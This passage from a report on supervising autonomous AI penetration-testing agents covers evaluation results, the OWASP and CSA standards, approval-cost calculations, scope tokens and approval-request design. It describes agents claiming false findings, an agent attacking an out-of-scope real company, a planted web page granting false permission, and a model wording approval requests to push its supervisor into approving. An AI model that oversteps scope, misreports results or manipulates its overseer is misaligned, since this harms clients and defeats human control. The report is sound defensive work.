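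The hint experiments tested only correct hints, which is a serious limitation. Each of Probst and colleagues' machines had one planted weakness, and the hint pointed towards it. They argue fairly that testers often have such information from scanning tools or earlier phases, but a supervisor on a client's network will sometimes point the agent to the wrong place. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of the harm this could do in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, which tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems. When they removed the built-in knowledge base from six of them, three improved significantly, one from 42 points to 57, mainly because the knowledge base had supplied material that didn't fit the target and misled the agents. A mistaken human hint could also mislead an agent, perhaps more strongly in a system such as PenTest2.0, where the prompt tells the model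 to evaluate a tester's hint first (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, *PenTest2.0*, 2025).

Some failures need more than a hint that names the vulnerability. In tests on known vulnerabilities, Peng and colleagues found that about 57% of runs correctly identified the vulnerability but failed to build a working exploit. On a challenge that required combining several weaknesses, only about 17% of runs completed the chain.

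Hints also seem a poor solution when agents lose passwords and sessions between stages. In the review reported by Markovic, most failures to move between machines came from outdated information about the network. A supervisor could remind an agent of a password it found an hour ago, but only if the supervisor remembered it and noticed that the agent had lost it. A harness that keeps an accurate record is better suited to this task. PentestGPT's autonomous version, which stores its findings outside the model, never repeated a task with the same objective in its three Enigma runs. If a session has expired, the agent needs to check the current state of the system, and a supervisor's memory may be just as outdated as the agent's.

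### Agents against professional testers

Practice machines leave out much of what makes real testing difficult. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with ten professionals on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers ran two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours each and scored the first ten hours.

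The better version came second overall on a score combining the technical difficulty and severity of the findings, but the professionals were considerably more accurate.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | False positives (share of submissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 3% |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 18% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 45% |

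These counts are calculated from the percentages that Lin and colleagues give for each tester, and the professionals' total includes weaknesses that several of them found. ARTEMIS produced its false positives despite having a component that tries to reproduce each finding before submission. In one case it reported successful logins because the server had returned a normal response code, but the server was sending it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

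The trial does not show that ARTEMIS could work without people. Nobody directed it, but a researcher watched each session and could stop it, and the university's IT staff manually approved flagged actions that their defences would otherwise have blocked. The paper's cost figures cover only the use of the models. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but five of its 11 findings were wrong. The more accurate version cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 the paper gives for a professional.

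The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control tool, but ARTEMIS missed it because the agent works poorly with graphical interfaces. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers could not load it. A team of both might find more than either alone, but the trial had no mixed teams.

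Lin and colleagues did run a small test of hints. For each of four weaknesses that ARTEMIS had missed, they gave its GPT-5 version five levels of hint, with one attempt of up to two hours per level. According to their results table, the agent found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to examine. It found each weakness at least once across the five levels. The paper's text contradicts the table on one weakness. The researchers conclude that the agent's main difficulty is recognising a weakness, not exploiting it. That agrees with Probst and colleagues' finding for small models, though one attempt per level is very little evidence.

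### Checking the findings

How much checking a person must do depends heavily on the model. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub lists February 2026 results on CyberExplorer, a benchmark with 40 vulnerable web services. Of the models listed, Qwen 3 reported the most flags, but only 17.6% were correct; the percentages imply three real flags out of 17. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about nine of the ten it reported, and GPT-5.2 about six of ten. A person would have to check nearly six of Qwen 3's flags for every real one, compared with just over one for Opus 4.5.

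Eight of the 13 systems that Peng and colleagues tested claimed a false flag at least once, and switching to a better model, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, did not eliminate such claims. An agent may also stop early after a false claim and miss real vulnerabilities.

Software can do this checking on a benchmark. *PACEbench* (2025) reports that many models invented flags and that an automatic validator consistently rejected them. A client's network has no flags, so somebody must decide whether a reported weakness is real and whether it matters to the business. Software can reproduce some findings first, as ARTEMIS tries to do, but ARTEMIS still makes enough errors to leave a person plenty to correct.

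There is little evidence on how long checking an agent's findings takes. More than 15 researchers spent four months reviewing the more than 1,500 logs from Peng and colleagues' experiments, or roughly 100 logs each. They were also analysing why agents failed, so a tester only confirming a finding would presumably need much less time. In the ARTEMIS trial, the research group and IT staff assessed the findings together, but the cost comparison leaves out their time.

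Removing false findings makes a report more accurate if the reviewer is right, but it is harder to establish how often reviewers are right. The ARTEMIS trial counted a finding as valid if its assessors accepted it, so its false-positive rates can't be used to measure how often the assessors were wrong. Reviewing the agent's findings also can't recover a weakness that the agent missed.

### Measured and assumed benefits

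The interventions with measured gains in success are dividing the work into steps and pointing the agent to the right place. The evidence that these can help is fairly good, but how much they would help on a real engagement is uncertain because the hints were accurate and many of the models were old. The trials also show how many errors a human reviewer would need to catch, but not how reliably reviewers catch them.

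Other benefits are mostly assumed. None of these experiments tested whether approving each exploit leads an agent to find more. It might if the supervisor suggests a better target when refusing, or it might just slow the agent down. Reminding an agent of a lost password or interrupting one that is stuck could plausibly help, but neither has been tested directly. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) scores how much human involvement different penetration-testing tasks need, but the scores are recommendations and don't measure what a human adds.

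The gains are measured in tasks solved, not in tasks solved per hour of human time. A one-line hint takes seconds to type, but the supervisor may first have to read much of the agent's work to know what to write.

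## Which actions should wait for a human's approval?

An agent may take thousands of steps in one engagement. Most, such as loading a web page, are too harmless to need approval, but a few could take the client's payment system offline. Two industry standards from 2026 offer some guidance on which steps need approval. They leave many cases to the testing firm and its client, who can settle some of these by comparing the expected loss from acting without approval with the cost of asking for it.

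### The OWASP standard

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, sets requirements for safely operating platforms that attack systems by themselves in its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), or APTS. The standard doesn't explain how to carry out a test. According to the project's summary, OWASP's *APTS*, it has 173 requirements in eight domains.

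| Domain | Requirements | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Scope Enforcement | 26 | Defining and enforcing the limits of the test |
| Safety Controls | 20 | Impact ratings, emergency stops, undoing changes |
| Human Oversight | 19 | Approval, escalation, operators' qualifications |
| Graduated Autonomy | 28 | The four autonomy levels |
| Auditability | 20 | Logs and the integrity of evidence |
| Manipulation Resistance | 23 | Hostile input from the target |
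| Supply Chain Trust | 22 | AI providers and data handling |
| Reporting | 15 | Validation of findings, disclosure of coverage |

Conformance has three cumulative tiers. A platform that meets the 72 requirements of Tier 1 should stay in scope, stop immediately when told to, and leave an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 requirements, mainly for transparency, tamper-proof logs and findings that others can verify. Tier 3 adds the last 16, for critical infrastructure and the highest autonomy level. Each requirement is either compulsory ("MUST") or recommended ("SHOULD").

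No organization certifies platforms against APTS, and OWASP lets vendors assess their own products without an outside audit. A claim of Tier 1 conformance may therefore mean only that the vendor went through the checklist itself, so a client should ask who made the assessment and what evidence supports it.

The standard is also at an early stage. According to SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026), the team at Astra Security, a testing vendor, started it and OWASP governs it. On 21 November 2026, the project page for OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* still listed 0.1.0 as the latest version and classed the work as an Incubator project. *Daily security note · Apr 23, 2026* (2026) describes two templates added within that version, one for configuring risk thresholds and one for recording who reviewed a critical finding,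 their qualifications and the evidence they used.

### Four levels of autonomy

Astra calls the four levels Assisted, Supervised, Semi-Autonomous and Autonomous. The titles of OWASP's requirements suggest the following division of work.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, Assisted | Run one technique, without going on to the next by itself | Chooses the target, the technique and its settings |
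| L2, Supervised | Chain several steps within one phase | Watches in real time and approves at set gates |
| L3, Semi-Autonomous | Complete a whole attack chain within set boundaries | Approves categories of action in advance and handles exceptions |
| L4, Autonomous | Run campaigns against several targets and adapt its strategy | Handles exceptions |

The original PentestGPT, whose operator typed commands that the model chose, fits none of these levels well.

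The levels also leave out how much harm an agent can do. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* distinguishes what an agent may do (its authority) from how independently it may do it (its autonomy). An L3 agent that can only read public web pages is less dangerous than an L1 agent with write access to the client's main database. A supervisor therefore needs a list of each agent's permitted actions as well as its level.

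A blog post, *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), criticises L4 for letting the agent discover new targets when APTS elsewhere requires an immutable scope. The two are compatible if the agent can only select systems within a boundary the client has already approved, such as a new server in the client's own address range. If the agent could add systems from outside that boundary, the two would conflict, and the immutable scope should take priority because it is compulsory from Tier 1, while target discovery is only a Tier 3 recommendation.

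### Where APTS requires a human decision

Seven of the Human Oversight requirements directly concern when a person decides, and all seven are compulsory from Tier 1. HO-001 requires approval gates at L1 and L2. HO-004 requires an "authority delegation matrix", a table of who may approve what. For example, a supervisor at the testing firm might be allowed to approve an exploit on a test server, while only the client's operations manager could approve one on the live payment system. Without such a table, a supervisor in a hurry can easily accept a risk that only the client should accept.

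HO-010 requires a human decision before any irreversible action. Unlike HO-001, its title names no autonomy level, so it appears to apply at L3 and L4 too. If so, APTS settles part of the disagreement between XBOW and Terra, because even a highly autonomous agent must wait for a person's decision before it deletes data. APTS leaves open whether the larger group of intrusive but reversible exploits needs approval.

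The other four requirements cover situations in which an agent that was working by itself must escalate to a person:

- **Unexpected findings (HO-011).** The agent might find signs that a real criminal is already inside the network.
- **Impact above the agreed threshold (HO-012).** The client's website might slow down sharply during a scan.
- **Uncertain scope (HO-013).** A server might carry the client's name but sit in another company's data centre.
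- **Legal and compliance triggers (HO-014).** A folder might turn out to contain medical records.

HO-013 calls this "confidence-based escalation". This could be a weakness if it relies on the agent's own confidence. In Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and an agent making that mistake may be confident it has the right system. A better trigger would be something the harness can check, such as whether the server appears on the client's signed list.

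It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. An agent that creates a user account can delete it afterwards, but nobody can undo the exposure of customers' medical records, even if the agent only read them. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a non-binding implementation guide, recommends logging the system's state before and after each reversible action and testing the rollback procedure. A database backup makes a deletion reversible only if the restoration works, and even then the client may lose any orders that arrived after the backup.

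The same guide sorts actions by impact in requirement SC-006. Low-impact actions run automatically, medium ones need standard approval, high ones need approval from someone with more authority, and critical ones need a senior person's approval plus live confirmation from the operator. SC-006 has no prohibited level, although its title ends with the word "Prohibited". Outright bans come from a separate requirement for hard deny lists, SE-009.

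OWASP recommends basing these levels on cumulative impact. That would help with damage that builds up over many small steps, as when OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service. In the guide's formula, the risk score from an action fades over time:

risk now = initial risk × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time in hours, and λ is 0.1 for a normal engagement or 0.05 for a sensitive one. With λ at 0.1, about 67% of the score remains after four hours. But the guide also recommends resetting the score to zero after four hours without new risk, so most of the reduction comes from the reset. An agent on a 15-hour run could strain a server, spend four hours on harmless reading, and then continue with a score of zero. Another example in the guide halves the weight of any impact more than five minutes old, whereas the formula would leave 99% of it after five minutes. A testing firm should choose values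 that suit the systems it is testing instead of copying these defaults.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's standard

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released a second standard, the *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard* (APAS), on 4 November 2026. It overlaps with APTS on oversight and safety, but APTS covers whether a platform operates safely, while APAS covers whether a client or auditor can rely on the platform's results. An APAS certificate would not certify that the platform is safe to deploy.

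As of November 2026, a client cannot obtain an independent certificate under either standard because the Cloud Security Alliance's rules forbid issuing any until it has published an evaluator's guide and two other supporting documents.

APAS describes the human's role on two scales. Execution autonomy runs from X1, where a person leads, through X2, where the agent leads and people can help with the analysis, to X3, where they can't. Collaboration runs from C1, where people are the main operators, to C4, where nobody except those overseeing the agent takes part until it has finished. Not every combination is allowed. For example, X1 goes only with C1, and X3 can't go with C2, in which people and agents repeatedly hand work to each other.

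X3 still allows safety interventions. A test would presumably remain X3 if the supervisor refused a dangerous exploit, but would become X2 if the supervisor also suggested a better target, because that helps with the analysis. The class can therefore show whether the agent found the weaknesses by itself, without discouraging anyone from stopping it. APAS also requires stronger safety measures as autonomy rises, as human participation falls and as actions become harder to reverse. Its emphasis on reversibility agrees with HO-010.

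If a safety gate stops the agent from testing part of a system, APAS requires the report to list that part as untested because of the gate, not as something the agent failed to discover. Without this rule, a vendor could make its coverage look better by weakening its checkpoints. When repeating an exploit would be unsafe, APAS also allows an evaluator to confirm the weakness from preserved evidence, so the supervisor doesn't have to approve the exploit a second time. The conditions for this are strict, and include collecting the evidence by a route the agent doesn't control alone.

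Vendors had a large part in both standards. The four people named as lead authors and contributors of APAS all work for Terra Security, and Astra started APTS.

### When asking is worth the cost

Which actions need a supervisor's approval should depend on how likely an error is and whether the reviewer would notice it, as well as how much harm it would do. The labels "irreversible" and "high impact" don't settle whether an ordinary exploit that will probably do no harm needs approval. The pattern catalogue entry *V1 — Human-in-the-Loop* suggests a simpler rule of stopping wherever an error would do more harm than the delay. Taken literally, this would stop almost everything, because nearly any error on a live system does more harm than a few minutes' wait.

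Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the reviewer notices and refuses, and c the cost of the review and the delay. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the review adds c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that d is 0.8, L is $50,000 and c is $10, which covers ten minutes of a professional's time at the $60 an hour used in the ARTEMIS trial if the delay costs nothing. Asking is then worth the cost when p exceeds 10 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 1 in 4,000, so a tester could have good reason to ask even about an exploit they consider very safe.

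The rule assumes that a reviewer never refuses a harmless action. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of them, and each wrong refusal loses $200 worth of evidence, asking costs about $4 more per request. This raises the threshold to about 1 in 2,900, which makes little difference here. Wrong refusals would matter more if the reviewer were very cautious or the action were central to the test.

#### When nobody knows the chance of harm

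A bigger difficulty is that p is usually unknown. After using an exploit 300 times without harm, a tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of harm is below about 1 in 100. With c still at $10 and d at 0.8, the following table shows how many harmless uses a tester would need, at the same confidence, before letting the agent act without asking. The calculation assumes that the uses are independent and the systems comparable.

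| Loss if the action is harmful | Asking pays if the chance of harm exceeds | Harmless uses needed to show that it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| $500 | 1 in 40 | About 120 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 400 | About 1,200 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 4,000 | About 12,000 |

An exact value of p is therefore often unnecessary. For a $50 loss, a tester can usually tell that the chance of harm is below 1 in 4. For a $50,000 loss, very few firms will have 12,000 records of the same exploit on similar systems, so the agent should ask for approval. Better data would help mostly with losses between these two amounts.

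Rates from other settings are a poor basis for estimating p. Unsanctioned actions appeared in AISI's runs about 1,900 times as often as unauthorised access in the runs Anthropic reviewed. The two organisations counted different things, and the models and network settings also differed. Both counted runs rather than single actions. A firm that took p from one of these sources could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

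Reversibility is often a better guide when p is unknown, because it depends mainly on the action and the client's backups. Before the test starts, someone can usually determine whether an action can be undone.

#### When more requests make the reviewer less careful

The rule also treats each request separately, although a reviewer who receives many requests may examine each one less carefully. Suppose, as an invented example, that a day includes 10 risky actions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and 190 safer ones, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of the same loss. With d at 0.8, asking about a safer action saves an expected $20 and costs $10, so under the rule all 200 actions should wait for approval.

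Asking about only the 10 risky actions saves an expected $4,000 and costs $100, for a net benefit of $3,900. Asking about all 200 would raise the net benefit to $5,800 if d, the share of harmful requests the reviewer catches, stayed at 0.8. But if the extra requests reduced d to 0.4, the net benefit would fall to $1,900, because the reviewer would also miss more of the risky actions. Asking about everything is better here only if d stays at or above about 0.61. The decision to add a request should therefore account for the attention it takes away from other requests. How quickly detection falls in practice has to be measured.

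When d is low, a firm can also misread the rule and run a dangerous action automatically. For example, if the target has deceived the agent, the reviewer may have almost no chance of noticing. With d at 0.01, asking about a possible $50,000 loss pays only if p exceeds 1 in 50. Below that, this reviewer's approval isn't worth its cost, but the action may still be unsafe to run automatically. The firm may need a different check, such as the client's own server log, or it may need to forbid the action.

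### What the harness should decide without asking

The harness should refuse, without asking, to attack a system that the client has not authorised, because no calculation of this kind can justify the attack and a supervisor has no power to permit it. Microsoft's tutorial on approval workflows describes a suitable structure, in which a policy written in code allows a tool call, denies it or escalates it to a person. The policy always allows safe actions, such as searching documents, and always denies irreversibly destructive ones.

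Dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, describes how the client's permission could become something a harness can enforce. The client's authorisation takes the form of a signed digital token. It names the client, the operator, the engagement, the permitted systems, the most serious kind of action allowed, and the period in which testing may run. Before each action, the harness checks that:

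- the signature is valid and the date falls within the permitted period;
- the token was issued for this harness and nobody is reusing an old one;
- the target and the action are within both the token's limits and the harness's own settings.

The token sets the maximum scope of the test. The agent or the supervisor can narrow that scope during the test, but neither can widen it. If the agent discovers a server outside that scope that seems worth testing, the client has to sign a new token before the agent can test it.

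The type of signature also matters. In the version that dos Santos tested, the client and the testing firm would share one secret key, so a valid signature proves only that someone with the key, possibly the testing firm itself, made the token. He recommends a signature that the harness can check but only the client can produce.

He applied this framework to NeuroSploit, an open-source harness he developed. NeuroSploit accepted a valid token, refused both a forged token and one signed with the wrong key, and recognised an expired one. When the settings included a server outside the authorisation, it removed that server from the scope. But when the main target was outside the authorisation, NeuroSploit began gathering information about it anyway, and the log recorded the start of the engagement as allowed.

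This gap is serious because an operator could trigger it by entering the wrong address at the start. Anyone who checked the log later would then be misled. All 312 of NeuroSploit's automated tests, including 27 on tokens and scope, passed on the same version. Dos Santos reported the fault himself and therefore rates his system as only partly enforcing authorisation. He has not yet run all the harder tests he proposes, such as redirects that lead out of scope or an address that changes during the test. A firm that relies on a scope check should try to start a test against an out-of-scope address that it owns and confirm that the harness refuses.

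He found no claim of this kind of signed, enforced authorisation in the material he examined on four other systems, including PentestGPT. Their code may still have scope limits, and the newer PentestGPT does.

The harness also needs a list of permitted tools. OWASP's implementation guide recommends keeping this list in a file outside the model and checking it before every tool call. The list should also limit what each tool may do. Listing a web-fetching tool does little to restrict the agent if it can fetch pages from anywhere, and a general command-line tool can make the list useless because the agent can run almost anything through that tool.

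Code should also enforce rate limits, since a person cannot usefully approve a hundred requests a second. The guide suggests starting limits of 50 simultaneous connections and 100 requests a second for low-impact actions, and 5 connections and 10 requests a second for critical ones. It also suggests a total limit of 5 gigabits a second for the engagement. That is probably far more than a small company's website could handle, so the firm should adjust the numbers to the target, as the guide advises.

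Automatic stops are useful, but unlike an approval checkpoint, they take effect only after a problem has begun. With the guide's starting values, a monitor checks a critical system every 30 seconds and ends the test after five failed checks in a row. By then, the system may have been down for two minutes or more. If an exploit might crash the payment server, a person should decide beforehand whether to run it.

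In a penetration test, the list of forbidden actions should come from the rules of engagement. OpenAI's guidance on guardrails recommends denying out-of-scope systems, credential theft, data exfiltration, destructive changes and access to production systems, and pausing ambiguous or high-risk actions for approval. Those are sensible defaults for developers, but a client that has paid for a test of its live systems would get little from an agent that could not touch them, and testers often need to find out whether an attacker could steal a password.

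### An example: testing an online shop

Suppose a firm is testing an online shop. The client has authorised attacks on the web server, the order server and an administration server, and has supplied two test customer accounts. There is also a copy of the shop's database with made-up customers. The payment provider is a separate company and is out of scope.

The table sorts six actions the agent might take. The chances and losses are guesses for this example, with d at 0.8 and c at $10 as before.

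| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected saving from asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the web server within a rate limit | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $0.04 | Automatic |
| Use one test account to try to read the other's basket | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.08 | Automatic |
| Try a password found on the web server on the administration server | 1 in 200 | $20,000 | $80 | Approval required |
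| Run an exploit that might crash the order server | 1 in 50 | $50,000 | $800 | Approval required |
| Open a backup file that probably contains real customers' details | 1 in 20 | $30,000 | $1,200 | Approval required |
| Write to the production database | 1 in 20 | $200,000 | $8,000 | Forbidden |

The scan can run without approval only because the harness enforces the rate limit. Without the limit, the chance of overloading the site might be 1 in 100, and the expected saving from asking for approval would rise to $40. The basket test depends on a similar restriction. Both accounts in the test belong to the testers, so a successful test exposes no customer's data, but the harness must stop the agent from going on to open real customers' baskets.

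Whether to ask before using the found password is the closest decision. If the chance of harm were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200, asking would save only $8 and no longer be worthwhile. Keeping the password record that the review of 111 studies recommends might lower the risk enough that using the password wouldn't need approval. The client would have to agree in advance to the use of found passwords on that server.

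For the order server, the authority matrix might require approval from both the supervisor and the shop's operations manager. The manager knows things the supervisor probably doesn't, such as whether a sale starts in an hour. They could agree to run the exploit at 4 a.m. with an engineer on call, which would reduce both L and p.

Even a read-only action, such as opening the backup file, can need approval. The person responsible for data protection at the shop should decide whether to allow it, and may well refuse. An outsider's ability to reach the file is already a serious finding, and the agent can often demonstrate it from the file's name and size without opening the file.

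Under the rule alone, writing to the production database would require approval, since asking saves an expected $8,000. But a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful writes still leaves an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × $200,000, or $2,000. The evidence would have to be worth more than that to justify the risk, and the agent can get much the same evidence by writing to the copy. The firm and the client therefore forbid the action, and the harness refuses it without sending an approval request. This is stricter than HO-010, which requires only a human decision before an irreversible action. Another client, with no copy of its database, might reasonably allow one carefully prepared write.

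The agent might also follow the shop's checkout page to the payment provider. The provider is out of scope, so the harness blocks the connection regardless of the expected saving.

The sorting works only if each approval covers a specific action. If the agent asks to use the password it found "and continue from there", it might then open the backup or run the risky exploit under the same approval. The supervisor should either approve the login alone or judge the request by the most harmful step it would permit.

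## What should an approval request show, and what happens while the agent waits?

A supervisor can hold an agent to a specific action only if the request describes that action exactly. The approval must apply only to the action shown, and the harness has to enforce that limit.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The request should show the exact command the harness will run rather than a paraphrase, as the software consultancy MetaCTO recommends in its article *Human Oversight of AI Agents*. "Check the login page" could describe a single page view or ten thousand password guesses, and a supervisor who sees the command can tell which.

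The request also has to name the target. Elastic, which sells search and security software, warns in its advice on automated incident response that approving a request without an explicit target can authorise far more than the reviewer intended.

The harness should check the target against the client's signed scope list. Nothing the target returns can count as proof that it is in scope. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* gives the hypothetical example of a web page with a notice that the tester may now attack a production database. It also describes how, in a team of agents, one agent's reconnaissance can make an out-of-scope system look legitimate to the agent that writes the exploits. The request should therefore show both the target and where it came from.

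The request should next show the supervisor the expected effect, including what will change, for how long, and who might notice. It should also explain how to undo the action and name a person who can do so if the agent fails to.

The supervisor should also see the unedited tool output that led the agent to propose the action. Elastic argues that without evidence, a person who clicks "Approve" is only accepting the automation's confidence. Raw output lets the supervisor notice when the agent has misread something, though it won't help if the target has returned false information, as in the ATOBench experiments.

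Evidence from a penetration test may contain passwords or customers' details, so it should also reach the reviewer securely. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends showing the context in the same authenticated interface where the reviewer approves or denies the request. For reviewers who have to decide by email, it suggests using links that soon expire.

Finally, the request should list the alternatives, including doing nothing. An agent may propose an exploit when a question to the client's administrator would settle the matter without risk.

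All this takes time to read. AWS advises structuring the context so that the main decision factors stand out. In practice, that probably means showing a short excerpt of the evidence with a link to the full output.

### A poor request and a good one

Suppose the agent testing the online shop suspects that the form for customers' product photos accepts files that are not photos. It wants to upload a harmless text file to find out. A poor request might read:

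> Confirm the upload weakness on the shop's server? This is a routine, low-risk step, and testing cannot continue without it.
>
> **Yes, continue** (selected) · More options

A good request for the same action might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Upload one text file containing the words "Authorised test, please ignore"; one attempt, no retries |
| Target | The customer photo folder on the web server |
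| Scope | The web server is item 1 on the client's signed list; the rules of engagement allow test uploads; the harness checked both at 14:02 |
| Expected effect | Anyone who knows the file's address can read it; on the hour, the site copies new files into its public gallery |
| Undo | The harness deletes the file after ten minutes; the shop's administrator can delete it if that fails |
| Evidence | The form's unedited list of accepted file types, which includes text files |
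| Alternatives | Ask the administrator to check the form's settings, or report the weakness as unconfirmed |
| Deadline | The harness refuses the request at 14:17 if nobody has answered |
| Answers | Approve · Approve with changes · Refuse · Stop the test |

The poor request leaves out which of the shop's three servers the agent means and what "confirm" involves. It could describe the text file or something much more dangerous. Its claim that testing can't continue is false, since the agent could ask the administrator or move on to another part of the shop.

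The poor request also leaves out the gallery. If the supervisor approves the upload by 14:17, the harness will delete the file well before 15:00, but the same approval at 14:55 could put a strange message in front of the shop's customers. A supervisor can see this risk from the good request and might shorten the ten minutes to two for safety.

The harness should supply most of the approval request, because it holds the actual command and can fill in the action, target, scope check and deadline itself. The model will usually have to supply the expected effect and the alternatives. The screen should label these as the agent's claims so the supervisor knows which parts to doubt.

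### One command, a class of actions or a whole plan

The upload request covers a single command. A supervisor can also approve a class of actions, such as all test uploads to the web server, or a plan for a whole phase of the test.

| The supervisor approves | What the approval lets through | When it should lapse |
|---|---|---|
| One command | One run, on one target, with the settings shown | After the run, at the deadline, or if the target changes first |
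| A class of actions | Every action that fits the description, including ones the supervisor hasn't thought of | After a set number of uses or hours, after the first unexpected effect, or when the scope or the model changes |
| A plan | The listed steps, some of whose details depend on earlier results | At the end of the phase, or as soon as the agent wants to depart from the plan |

An approval request should cover a single command at APTS level L1, a phase plan at L2 and a class of actions at L3. At L2, according to *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?*, the agent must ask before it moves from reconnaissance to exploitation. At L4 the human approves nothing and reads weekly summaries of what the agent has done.

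Approving a class saves the supervisor a great deal of time, but the risk accumulates with each use. If each action has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that at least one of n independent actions does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the shop example, trying a found password on the administration server had a 1 in 200 chance of causing harm. If the supervisor approves that class of action and the agent tries 50 passwords, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is about 22%. A limit of five uses reduces it to about 2.5%. A class approval without a use limit is therefore hard to justify for anything riskier than the actions that already run automatically.

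OWASP (2026) requires "Pre-Approved Action Categories and Decision Trees" from Tier 2 of APTS (AL-015). A decision tree could make approving a whole class of actions safer by adding conditions. For example, the agent may upload a test file only if the server's response time is normal and no earlier test file remains.

Approving a plan lets a supervisor catch strategic mistakes, such as scheduling heavy scanning during a sale or leaving out the server the client cares about most. Astra Security's *OWASP APTS* (2026), a guide for buyers and developers, suggests asking vendors whether they can show a preliminary test plan before any offensive action. But a plan can't show the exact commands the agent will run, because those depend on what it finds during the test. It makes sense for the supervisor to approve a plan for each phase and still decide separately on each risky command.

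Approvals can also go out of date. If a supervisor approves an exploit on Monday because the target is a spare server, and the client moves live orders onto it on Wednesday, the reason for the approval no longer applies. Elastic makes a similar point about incident response, where an approval with no time limit can stay in force after the evidence that justified it is out of date.

### How the agent can influence its supervisor

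The poor upload request's reassuring wording, hidden option to refuse and preselected answer would push a hurried supervisor towards approval. A language model may produce all three without any intention to deceive. On 1 May 2026, OWASP added an advisory practice on this problem, HO-A02, to APTS. *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions* (jorgeraad, 2026) proposed the addition on GitHub. Its author is an engineer at Pensar, a company with an open-source harness for security testing.

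According to the proposal, none of the existing APTS requirements on approval covers the form of the question. An audit trail could therefore show that the operator approved an action without showing that the screen had highlighted one choice and made the safer one hard to see. HO-A02 has four remedies, which the proposal lists in order of the cost of building them:

1. The log distinguishes a supervisor who actively chose an answer from one who clicked through a default.
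2. The log records which model and which prompt shaped what the supervisor saw.
3. The log keeps the full set of options, including any that the system filtered out before the supervisor saw them.
4. For high-impact decisions, the screen has no preselected answer and gives refusing or aborting the same visual weight as approving. Developers should also consider putting the options in random order and, for the most severe actions, making the supervisor type a confirmation.

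The first three remedies help someone who reviews the decision later. They could reveal, for instance, that a model had removed "refuse" from a quarter of its requests. Only the fourth changes what the supervisor sees when deciding, so a firm that starts with the cheapest remedy will improve its records before its decisions.

jorgeraad supports the proposal with general findings from research on how people use computers, such as the tendency to accept defaults and to favour the first option. Those tendencies are well known, but the proposal gives no measurement of how strongly they affect people who supervise penetration tests. The remedies also leave the model free to write "routine, low-risk step". Having the harness write as much of the request as possible would deal with that more directly.

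HO-A02 is advisory, and OWASP explains on the project's front page that advisory practices don't count towards any tier or affect conformance. A platform could therefore claim full conformance while showing its supervisors requests like the poor one. The project's maintainer marked HO-A02 as a candidate for promotion in version 0.2.0, which OWASP had not released by 21 November 2026.

### Pausing, redirecting and stopping

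While a request is open, the agent must not carry out the action it has asked about. The system's designers decide whether it can do anything else. An Internet-Draft by Sato, an unfinished proposal for a technical standard on human decisions about agents, prohibits moving to a new state while a decision is pending and treats read-only operations separately. Allowing all read-only operations would be too permissive in a penetration test, since opening a backup file full of customers' details can do harm. It would be safer to let the agent continue only with actions that already run without approval and don't assume the request will be approved.

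APTS has separate requirements for pausing, redirecting and stopping, all compulsory from Tier 1.

HO-006 calls for a "graceful" pause that preserves the agent's state. The agent can resume properly only if the harness has saved the plan, the findings, the open approval request, and a list of any files or accounts the agent has created on the client's systems. The harness also has to deal with whatever is running when the pause begins. A scan can usually stop at once, but interrupting a half-finished change may leave the system worse off than finishing or reversing it would.

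If the agent waits a few hours for approval, logins may expire and the client's servers may restart, so the harness should check the saved state against the real systems before the agent continues. It should also repeat the scope check, because the permitted testing hours may have ended.

HO-007 requires that a supervisor be able to redirect an agent in the middle of an engagement, which is more useful than only being able to approve or refuse. Sato's draft includes decisions to approve, approve with constraints, redirect, terminate and defer. MetaCTO recommends letting the reviewer edit an action before approving it, and APTS has a similar Tier 2 recommendation (AL-009). An edited command is a new command, so the harness must check its scope again. Any approval that depended on the old plan should lapse.

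Strobes, another testing vendor, also lets its agents ask the operator questions, which is often better than letting them guess. In one of its examples, the agent asks which pattern of subdomains (addresses under a company's main one) should be in scope. A supervisor can answer from the client's signed list, but only the client can answer if the list doesn't settle the question.

HO-008 requires a kill switch that stops the agent immediately and saves a record of what it was doing (a "state dump"). A supervisor should pause the agent to settle a question and stop it if it is causing damage or has left the scope. According to Astra Security, the kill switch must operate at any sign that exploitation is degrading a service.

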